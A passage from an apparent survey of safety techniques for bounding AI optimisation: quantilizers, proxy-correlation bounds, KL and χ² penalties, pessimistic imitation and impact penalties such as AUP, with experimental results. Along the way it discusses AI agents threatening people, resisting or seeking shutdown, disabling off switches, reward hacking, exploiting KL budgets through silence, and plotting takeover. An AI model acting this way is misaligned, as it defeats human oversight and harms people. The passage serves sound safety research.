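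The reply is convincing for disturbing pictures, where the first failure does little damage. It is weaker for an AI that can do serious harm on its first attempt. People may ignore small misbehaviour, which gives the AI a reason to do something they can't ignore.

The AI's choice also depends heavily on how patient it is. Suppose finishing its work leads to shutdown in ten days with a probability of 99 per cent, while a threat leads to shutdown within the hour with a probability of 95 per cent. If only eventual shutdown matters, the work is the better choice. But reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and with a discount of just 1 per cent a day, the work is worth about 0.90 and the threat 0.95. Responding to threats with a slow shutdown could reverse this result, but only if people can take away the AI's computing power before it carries out the threat.

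An AI that neither seeks nor resists shutdown would be better. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that suggest why this is difficult. Agents that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try either to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button or to make them press it, even when doing so leaves the agents worse off. Goldstein and Robinson accept the second tendency and try to make it safe.

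### Whether safe simple goals are easy to find

In discussions of simple goals, someone often proposes a goal, someone else finds a loophole, and after a few rounds of patching they conclude that no patch will ever be enough. Optimists can reply that this conclusion is premature, because each new loophole may be harder to use than the last. If each patch makes a takeover of the world less likely, the process looks more like ordinary debugging.

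The optimistic argument has these premises:

1. Taking over the world requires a certain level of capability, and doing so without breaking a given set of constraints requires a higher level.
2. Designers can add constraints until the required level is far above that of the first general AI systems.
3. Less capable systems are easier to build, so they will probably come first.

Early systems will probably be unable to take over the world within their constraints. For example, an AI might be told to make at most a million paperclips in a year, for under $10,000, without causing any human death or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years. Taking control of billions of people without a single fatal accident is much harder than just taking control. If the AI already has a working paperclip machine, the constraints only need to make a takeover a worse option than using the machine,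 rather than impossible.

But whether it is the better option depends on how the AI chooses. An AI that only maximises the probability of success ignores how easy a plan is. If a takeover would raise that probability from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, the AI prefers the takeover. Requiring only a threshold probability removes this preference, but a takeover would still meet the threshold. A $10,000 budget limits what the AI spends but does not stop it from taking resources without paying. The ban on causing deaths could help much more, because it counts directly against drastic plans, provided the AI correctly judges what causes a death.

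The second premise also depends on constraints failing independently. If an AI has a 50 per cent chance of getting around each of five constraints, and these chances are independent, it has about a 3 per cent chance of getting around all five. If a single trick, such as tampering with the records of both deaths and spending, defeats them all, that chance is still 50 per cent. Constraints written by the same people are likely to share blind spots, so designers gain more from a few very different constraints than from many similar ones.

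The argument is most persuasive when the system has limited capability and the floor is low. It can support the claim that an early system with well-chosen constraints is unlikely to take over the world. It gives much less reason to expect that the system will avoid ordinary disasters, since a system could ruin a town without coming close to taking over the world. The argument also assumes that the trained system pursues the goal its designers wrote down.

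### Bounded targets in language models

Language models can follow written goals without further training, so researchers can easily test whether they treat a bounded target as bounded. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which were small models even by the standards of the time. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the instructions, the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two numbers.

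In the simplest bounded task, the model has to keep a quantity near a target. At each step, the quantity changes by the amount the model chooses to consume plus a random whole number between −5 and 3. Each unit of consumption earns one point. If the quantity is more than ten units from the target, the model loses ten points for every unit of the difference. Both models usually kept the quantity close to the target, and the few failures did not involve runaway consumption.

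With two independent targets, both models sometimes drove one quantity far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps, then began to overconsume the second resource and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it kept increasing its consumption by five units and finished almost 11,000 units above the target. Near the end of that run, it was earning about 300 points a step from consumption and losing more than 100,000 for the overshoot.

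A separate task had no upper limits but diminishing returns, like the clinic. The models could divide ten units per step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120, and they lost points if the totals were uneven. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put almost everything into the first total and ended with 1,076 and 154. Its last ten units earned about one point, while the penalty for imbalance was 460. An explicit hint about the benefits of balance improved results, but even with it, GPT-4o mini ended one run with 125 and 1,105.

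Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta give examples instead of overall failure rates in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, so it is unclear how common these failures are. They report that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they had started to fail. They explain that averages would hide the pattern, since failures begin at different steps and can affect either quantity. A simple count of failed runs would not hide it, and without one the experiments can't be used to estimate the risk.

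The failures look like runaway optimisation, but they lowered the models' scores. A competent maximiser of the stated rewards would have stayed near both targets, so this is a different problem from the broomstick's. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions, fallen back on a habit of maximising, or treated a gain on one objective as making up for any loss on the other. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The instruction in the prompts to "optimise for the best rewards" may also have contributed, since the rewards included a point for every unit consumed.

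Results from two small models may not apply to more capable ones, but they show that a model can understand a bounded target and still fail to keep to it, since the same models handled both targets well for dozens of steps. Designers don't need a language model for a target this simple. A short program that makes up any shortfall and otherwise consumes nothing would keep both quantities within the permitted range almost all the time.

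## Staying close to known behaviour

A satisficer may flood the workshop because its rule doesn't distinguish drastic plans from ordinary ones. Designers can distinguish them with a *base policy*, a pattern of behaviour they trust to be roughly harmless, such as the way experienced people do the job. If the system chooses only among actions that the base policy might produce, even a crude objective can help it pick the better ones.

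### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into an algorithm called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A q-quantilizer works in three steps:

1. Draw many actions from the base policy.
2. Rank them by their expected score on the proxy objective.
3. Pick one at random from the top fraction q.

For example, the email program could draw 10,000 ways a human assistant might deal with the inbox and rank them by how few unread messages remain. With q = 0.01, it would pick one of the best 100. Deleting the whole inbox would rank at the top, but human assistants hardly ever do it, so it would rarely be among the 10,000.

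Let γ(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The top fraction has a total base probability of q, so a random pick from it makes each of its actions 1/q times as likely as before. All other actions get a probability of zero. Therefore Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the expected harm from action a, and c is never negative, then

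E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The derivation holds whatever c measures, so the bound covers kinds of harm the designers never thought of.

No policy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, it would break the bound for a harm that only this action causes. A policy that respects the bound for every possible harm must therefore keep every action within that limit. The quantilizer scores highest among these policies because it raises the best actions to the limit, starting from the top, until the probabilities sum to one.

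Suppose the base policy causes a disaster in one choice in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer then causes a disaster in at most one choice in ten thousand. If that bound holds at each choice, the chance of a disaster over a hundred choices is at most 1 per cent. Over ten thousand choices, the upper limit on that chance reaches 100 per cent, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The same kind of bound applies to best-of-n sampling with language models. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability. In the earlier example, where one answer in 10,000 exploited a flaw, choosing from 100 candidates returned an exploit about 1 per cent of the time, almost exactly the limit.

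Experiments with best-of-n therefore bear on quantilizers too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that for a broad class of such methods, it is inevitable that true reward rises and then falls. This is compatible with the bound, which limits harm relative to the base policy but does not guarantee an improvement. The paper proposes hedging, or relying less on very high proxy scores, and introduces an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the right setting. In its experiments, hedging reduced reward hacking and gave more reward for a given departure from the original model.

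### What can go wrong with a quantilizer

The hundred-choice calculation assumes that the base policy's chance of disaster stays at one in a million in every situation the system reaches. But the system's earlier choices can change that chance. Suppose the email program destroys the owner's records if it turns off the backups, then empties the archive, then closes the account, and a human assistant takes each of these steps once in a hundred opportunities. The base chance of all three is one in a million. If each step scores highest when the system reaches it, a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time takes all three with certainty.

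The program could instead draw and rank whole sequences, which would limit the chance of this disaster to one in ten thousand. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of choices and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But it relies on a form of independence between costs that a disaster building up over several steps may violate.

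The guarantee also depends on how safe the base policy is. If people cause a particular disaster in 1 per cent of cases, the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100 per cent. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption that the base policy does little harm that the objective doesn't list, arguing that teachers may forget some possible failures when they write the objective but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That argument is plausible for conspicuous mistakes and less so for slow or distant harm that people cause without noticing.

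A harmless base policy may still be of little use. Suppose only one human attempt in ten thousand solves a problem. A 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most 1 per cent of the time. To make it succeed reliably, designers would have to lower q to 0.0001, which would raise the bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 1 per cent. In general, if the base policy succeeds with probability u and causes a disaster with probability d, designers can guarantee only that a quantilizer that reliably succeeds will cause a disaster with probability at most d/u. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people sometimes do very well and almost never do disastrously.

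A more accurate model of people is not necessarily a better base policy. A model that predicts one person's next action almost perfectly puts nearly all its probability on that action, so the quantilizer has little to choose from. Designers may prefer a distribution over what many competent people would do, or over the different ideas one person might have had.

Nothing in a quantilizer's design makes it preserve its own limits in the systems it builds. It ranks actions by the proxy score, and launching a program that maximises that score may rank very high. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base policy. This safeguard works in an office where nobody writes optimisation software. But in a laboratory where engineers launch such a program in 1 per cent of their sessions, a 0.01-quantilizer could launch one in every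 session. The engineers may have caused little harm only because they watched their programs closely afterwards.

Designers can undo the limit by using one quantilizer's behaviour as the base policy for the next. With q = 0.1, each round makes an action at most ten times as likely, but five rounds can make it 100,000 times as likely as it was originally.

### Proxies that correlate with true reward

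The quantilizer's bound holds even if the proxy has nothing to do with what people want. Designers usually have a better proxy than that, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out what they can gain from it. As in its definition of a hackable proxy, the paper assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. In a traffic simulator, for example, the designers want short commutes and use average speed as a proxy, which is reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. But when a system that controls some of the cars maximises average speed, it blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

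Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation carries no information about what happens when they do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise policies for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the base policy. They measure the difference by the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence):

χ² = Σ (new share − base share)² / base share

Let ΔV and ΔM be the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, and let σ_V and σ_M be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

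ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · (ΔM/σ_M − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

This holds for every policy that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error. Under the base policy, this error has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². Another policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

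With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the error can account for at most 0.3 standard deviations of proxy gain. If the proxy rises by 0.4, true reward rises by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only 0.2, true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.125.

The proxy gain ΔM/σ_M can never exceed √χ², and the bound guarantees an improvement only if the gain is more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum. The required share is 60 per cent for r = 0.8 and 95 per cent for r = 0.3, so with a weak proxy the gain must be close to its maximum for the guarantee to hold. The condition has the same form as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, with r as the cosine of the angle between the two rewards.

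The theorem suggests that a system should maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_M√(1 − r²). Any policy that scores at least as high as the base policy on this objective also has at least as much true reward. But designers have to estimate r, and rare disasters make that difficult. Suppose ordinary variation in true reward has a variance of 1, and a disaster that lowers true reward by 1,000 occurs once in a million cases. The disaster adds another 1 to the variance. If the proxy doesn't account for it, a correlation of 0.8 in ordinary cases falls to 0.57 across all cases, but a sample of 10,000 cases has a 99 per cent chance of containing no disaster.

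### When the bound permits no improvement

Sometimes the bound permits no improvement even though one is available. The base policy may already score highest on the proxy, or the only better policy may require an action that the base policy never takes. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are cases where the bound never rises above zero although a policy using only actions the base policy sometimes takes would improve both rewards.

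In a version of their construction with r = 0.5, a courier can choose between two roads on two days out of three and has no choice on the third. The base policy picks each road equally often.

| Kind of day | Share under the base policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good road | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad road | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| No choice | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Always taking the good road raises average true reward from 0 to 0.67 and average proxy reward from 0 to 0.33. The true gain is 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees only that true reward falls by no more than 0.60. The theorem also allows a loss for every smaller move towards the good road, so a system that maximises the penalised objective keeps choosing at random. For every correlation r, there are also cases where maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy, so r alone does not determine how much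 designers can gain.

### Which differences to penalise

Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence instead of χ² divergence, and the choice matters most for rare actions. A 0.01-quantilizer has a χ² divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 from its base policy (using natural logarithms). If the base policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same χ² divergence could cause it with a probability of about 1%, and one with the same KL divergence could cause it with a probability of about 38%.

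| Limit on the departure from the base policy | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
| χ² divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 38% |

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an action becomes, so rare, enormous errors can outweigh it.

It also matters whether designers compare a system with its base policy by its actions or by their consequences. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a system rewarded for using less insulin may give slightly less at each step than the base policy would. Each action looks ordinary, but the patients' blood glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities cannot guarantee that true reward won't fall. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing actions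 is equivalent to comparing consequences. The two comparisons differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) at the best penalty strength.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
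|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | none |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every system did worse than its base policy when trained without a penalty, and better with the χ² penalty on visits. In the traffic and glucose simulators, training with this penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, where the proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, it achieved only 11 per cent. Picking the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which designers don't have, but the χ² penalty on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.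 For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement.

### When the base policy is a learned imitator

In all these guarantees, "harmless" describes the base policy the system actually uses. This is usually a model trained to imitate people, because designers rarely have a trusted person's policy in a form a computer can sample from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable system may stay close to this model and still not behave like the people the model imitates.

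Part of the problem is that KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a bookkeeper never pays an unverified invoice, and her imitator pays one in a thousand. The divergence of the bookkeeper from the imitator is only 0.001, so the imitator scores very well by the usual training measure. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does what the bookkeeper never does. A system trained for reward can seek out the actions the bookkeeper never takes.

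The problem is worse in new situations, where a good imitator has to be unsure what the person would do. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the person and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that fits the bookkeeper's record, a longer one makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts that she will pursue the proxy almost perfectly. If the longer program needed only 20 extra bits, it would start with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Her past behaviour can't change that ratio, because both programs predicted it equally well.

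When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the maximising behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million. A system with a lifetime KL budget of 20 bits can then switch to that behaviour permanently. The switch uses little of this budget if the event and the objective are both simple to describe. More training data barely helps, since the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar difficulty with road conditions that are missing from their enormous datasets.

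A tight enough limit still makes switching rare. In this example, a 0.01-quantilizer that chose its whole course of action once would switch in at most one case in ten thousand. The argument also concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues checked whether a real language model has the same weakness.

In one experiment, an agent was trained to play a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens (word fragments), with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base policy. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for the positive sentiment of each student reply, with an empty reply scoring a neutral 0.5. With a total KL budget of 20 (in natural logarithms), the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either and the agent kept earning 0.5 per reply. The first few silences used much of the budget, but further silence used little more. With a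 budget of 10, the agent did the same with less success.

A budget of 10 allows a system to adopt behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the untrained base model over the agent in 85 per cent of cases with the smaller budget and 89 per cent with the larger. Making the conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token but did not make the silences less frequent. Designers should therefore limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

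The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with only a small penalty, turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that near-maximal reward generally comes from simple behaviour. Silence is a bad result, but hardly a disaster.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible accounts of the person it imitates and takes each action with the lowest probability that any account assigns to it. If one account predicts that the bookkeeper will pay an invoice with probability 0.7 and query it with probability 0.3, and another predicts 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator pays with probability 0.7 and queries with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability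 of 0.2, it asks the bookkeeper what to do.

If the correct account is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the bookkeeper does. A system within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the bookkeeper, and it can never take an action to which she gives zero probability. Designers can widen the set until it is as likely as they wish to contain the correct account, provided that the imitator considered that account at all, but a wider set also leads to more questions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities stays finite over unlimited time, so questions eventually become rare, though their total number may have no limit.

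The guarantee is much stronger than the one for an ordinary imitator, but nobody has tested it on a language model because the calculation is intractable and no good approximation exists. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might stand in for the set of plausible accounts. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every account that matters.

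## Penalising side effects

Staying close to a base policy requires a reliable model of how people behave, which designers may not have. They can instead keep the simple objective and add one general term to it, an *impact penalty*, which lowers the score in proportion to how much the system changes the world beyond its task:

score = task reward − λ · impact

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, so a higher λ makes the system more cautious. The hope is that this one term can protect everything the objective omits without anyone having to list it, including attributes that a maximiser would otherwise deplete.

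### How strong the penalty should be

Suppose an agent can carry out one of two plans or do nothing.

| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 8.4 | 2 | −30 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 7.6 | 6 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks plan A when λ is below 1/3, picks plan B when λ is between 1/3 and 4, and does nothing when λ is above 4. If an impact of 2 is acceptable and an impact of 8 is not, every λ between 1/3 and 4 is safe and useful.

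This range depends on the available plans. If plan B had an impact of 6, the range would shrink to between 1 and 1.33. With an impact of 7, the range would disappear, and the agent would switch from plan A to doing nothing at λ = 1.25. The agent picks the lower-impact plan at some λ only if that plan earns more reward per unit of impact than the other. The range can also disappear when the agent becomes more capable. If it discovers a plan that earns 100 with an impact of 20, it picks that plan at every λ below 5 and does nothing above 5.

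*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) therefore recommends a task reward with an upper limit that the AI can approach fairly easily. If no plan can earn more than 10 and λ is 1, the AI will prefer plan B, which scores 6, to any plan with an impact above 4, including plans nobody has thought of.

Designers rarely know all the plans, so they have to find λ by trial and error. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggest lowering λ until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower it a million times without effect and then skip the safe range at the next step. If plan B has an impact of 6, someone who starts at λ = 12 and keeps halving it sees the agent do nothing at 1.5 and pick plan A at 0.75.

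Smaller steps don't help if no safe range exists. Armstrong and Levinstein fear this may be common, because even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of later AIs. They suggest exempting one output, such as a message with stock-market advice, from the penalty. The penalty would then block other kinds of influence, but the message could still be dangerous.

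### Three measures of impact

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs with one in which it never starts. To give the second world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Let X be the event that the signal gets through.

The two worlds always differ in the position of some atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein group possible worlds into cells. Worlds in the same cell agree on millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell c:

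impact = max |P(c | X) − P(c | not X)|

Nobody has to measure these quantities, because the AI only estimates the probabilities. Unpredictable effects are not penalised. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a close election, the impact counts as low because nobody could have foreseen which way the breakfast would push the vote.

This formula can miss very large changes. Suppose a million cells are equally likely without the AI, and the AI moves the world into a different million cells, again equally likely. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so the penalty is negligible. Adding up the changes over all cells would catch this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow other versions of the formula.

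Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many situations the agent can still bring about. Let reach(x, y) be 1 if the agent is already in state y when it starts from x, less than 1 if getting there takes time, and 0 if it's impossible. If s is the current state, s′ the baseline state and N the number of states, then

impact = (1/N) · Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

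where the sum runs over all states y. This is *relative reachability*. An older measure asked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so one irreversible act already incurred the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred vases cost no more than breaking one.

Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases, but the penalty does not grow in proportion to their number. Suppose a state records only which of ten irreparable vases are whole, and the agent can break any of them at once. Breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, the second another quarter and the third another eighth, so breaking the last few adds almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which could correct this.

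Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. In *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

impact = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

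For example, if the agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after some action, the action's impact is (0 + 3 + 1)/20 = 0.2. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that stops people from switching it off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

| Measure | What changes | Baseline |
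|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Probabilities of coarse descriptions of the world | The AI never ran |
| Relative reachability | States the agent can still reach, counting only losses | The starting state, complete inaction, or inaction at the last step |
| AUP | Reward the agent could earn on other goals, counting gains and losses | Inaction at the current step |

### Gridworlds and the choice of baseline

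Krakovna and colleagues tested the second and third measures in gridworlds, tiny simulated environments made of squares. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds. They tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted, where 1 was ideal and 0 was the unwanted behaviour.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8. With a relative reachability penalty based on the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty gave the agent a reason to prevent it. The problem went away when the penalty instead compared the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, because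 the customer eats the sushi in that case too.

That baseline caused a different problem in a gridworld where the agent has to save a vase from falling off a belt. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so saving it counts as an impact for as long as it stays whole. With the standard version of relative reachability, which counts delays in reaching a state, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98. A *stepwise* baseline compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its last step only, so the agent is penalised once for each change and has no reason to undo its work.

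The penalty did help in the third gridworld, where the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with relative reachability or AUP.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. All the agents in this table except the one without a penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their environment.

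| Agent | Doesn't trap the crate | Doesn't bump into the person | Doesn't disable the off switch | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't block the pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, complete-inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
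| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

In this comparison, relative reachability used the complete-inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their design choices, so the table is stronger evidence for their baseline than for their measure. A version of AUP that learned without a model of the environment disabled the off switch because it looked only one step ahead and underestimated the effect of doing so.

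We can calculate the largest useful λ in these gridworlds. An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, after which it can earn nothing on any auxiliary goal, so finishing has an impact of exactly 1. The task reward is also 1, so the score for finishing is 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

### SafeLife

Gridworlds with a few dozen states contain only the side effects their designers put there. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours and dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. An agent moves around a grid and creates or removes patterns for points. Fragile green patterns lie in its way, but its score does not depend on them. At the end, the researchers measure how far the positions of the green cells differ from what they would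 have been without the agent.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. A λ of 1 gave a reasonable compromise on levels with static patterns, though the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger penalties, they tended to do nothing. On levels where "spawners" keep producing new cells at random, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners, much as the agent in the sushi example had a reason to take away the sushi.

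In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with just one auxiliary goal. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, and 3.9 million steps learning the task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The schedule differed slightly for the two harder creation tasks.

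| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns (easy) | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, an agent sometimes earned more reward with a penalty than without one. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped it learn. Agents penalised for changing cells caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on the second and third tasks, but they also earned less reward, and usually none near spawners. The researchers tested agents on the same levels used to train them, with eight levels in each set. In a separate test on the easy task, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, though AUP agents still caused fewer than agents with no penalty. A final λ of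 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values stopped it from moving.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that can be reused on other tasks.

### Language-model agents

AUP requires estimating how well an agent could achieve each auxiliary goal, which is hard when the agent is a language model that uses tools. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces these estimates with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker language models. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and the same overseer's score for a cautious baseline action.

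They also adjust λ while the agent works. After each step,

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

where the loss measures the harm in that step, α is the average loss the designers will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation, which is how the rule steers towards one violation in twenty steps.

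The rule works because a large enough λ always makes the agent choose the baseline action, if every other action has some penalty and there are finitely many states and actions. The threshold for λ is the highest ratio of extra reward to penalty over all actions and states, which is 4 in the example with plans A and B. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n steps exceeds α by at most ((threshold − starting λ)/η + 1)/n. With a threshold of 4, a starting λ of 0 and η = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 41 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.41 percentage points after 10,000, so the guarantee can be very weak in short runs.

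In practice, the rule did much better than that. Overman and Bayati tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players often gain by behaving badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Sonnet's possible actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table shows averages from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward | Highest λ |
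|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | – |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 0.82 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 0.57 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 0.49 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | – |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward, while the strictest lost about a quarter of the reward. Actual rates also stayed close to their targets in a test with coding agents that sometimes had secret instructions to insert security flaws. But in the game, Sonnet 4.5 also judged which options were violations, so the rates depend on its judgement. The method learns from violations after they happen, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

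Some other guards for language-model agents refuse actions outright instead of weighing impact against reward. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), POLAR blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse, and Progent gives each call only the permissions it needs. A ban on irreversible actions avoids having to choose λ, but it would stop a cook from breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues use this example to argue for a penalty instead of a ban.

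### When undoing or doing nothing is wrong

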